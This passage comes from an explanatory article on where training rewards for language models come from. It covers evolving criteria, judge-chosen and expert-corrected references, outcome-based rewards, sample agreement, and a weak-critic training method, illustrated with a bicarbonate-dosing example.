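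Criteria can also change during training, which *EvoRS* (2026) studies for writing and role-play. In one of the methods it compares, a language model reads the policy's latest answers after each step and adds criteria for what to do or avoid. Fixed criteria can't be adjusted for a strength or bad habit that appears only during training.

A developer could also replace a reference whenever a judge scores the policy's answer higher, but the judge's mistakes would accumulate. For example, if the judge overrates unsupported detail and picks the best of 16 answers as the new reference, it will tend to pick one with a lot of unsupported detail, and the next round will reward the policy for matching that answer. Keeping the original references and having experts check some of the replacements would make this drift easier to notice.

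Experts can also improve references by correcting model answers instead of writing from scratch. Suppose an expert working alone would make six of ten valid points, while a model makes seven and adds a false one. The expert removes the false point and adds two that the model missed. The corrected reference has nine valid points, more than either would have produced alone. Shi and colleagues found that corrected references made judges more accurate, but didn't use them to train a policy. The method also depends on experts noticing mistakes in fluent answers, which may be harder than avoiding mistakes in their own writing.

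### When no expert can write the better answer

If no expert can write an answer as good as the policy might produce, or correct one to that level, the reward needs another source of information. In their survey of reward sources, Yang and colleagues discuss three: outcomes in the world, agreement among a model's own samples, and models that help people find errors. They warn that rewards become easier to exploit and more prone to shared errors as they rely less on independent evidence.

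Outcomes provide the most independent evidence. For the patient with metabolic acidosis, a blood test four hours later would show whether the dose worked, even if the physician who wrote the reference had recommended a different one. But outcomes take time to observe and depend on much besides the answer, and it would be unethical to collect them by testing a policy's guesses on patients. Agreement among samples is easy to measure, but it can't correct a mistake the policy makes consistently.

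Help with finding errors may suit long answers best, because a critic doesn't need to know the right answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes a training method based on this idea:

1. The strong model writes several answers to a question.
2. A weaker model criticizes each one, without having to solve the problem or choose a winner.
3. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the criticism and acts as the teacher.
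4. Training moves the strong model toward the teacher's behavior, without showing it the criticism.

A weak critic might ask whether 390 mEq of bicarbonate risks overcorrection, which could prompt the strong model to reconsider the dose. The method relies on the criticism being useful and not misleading, and on the strong model already having the knowledge it needs. A physician could also act as the critic by questioning one calculation or claim at a time, even in an answer the physician couldn't have written.
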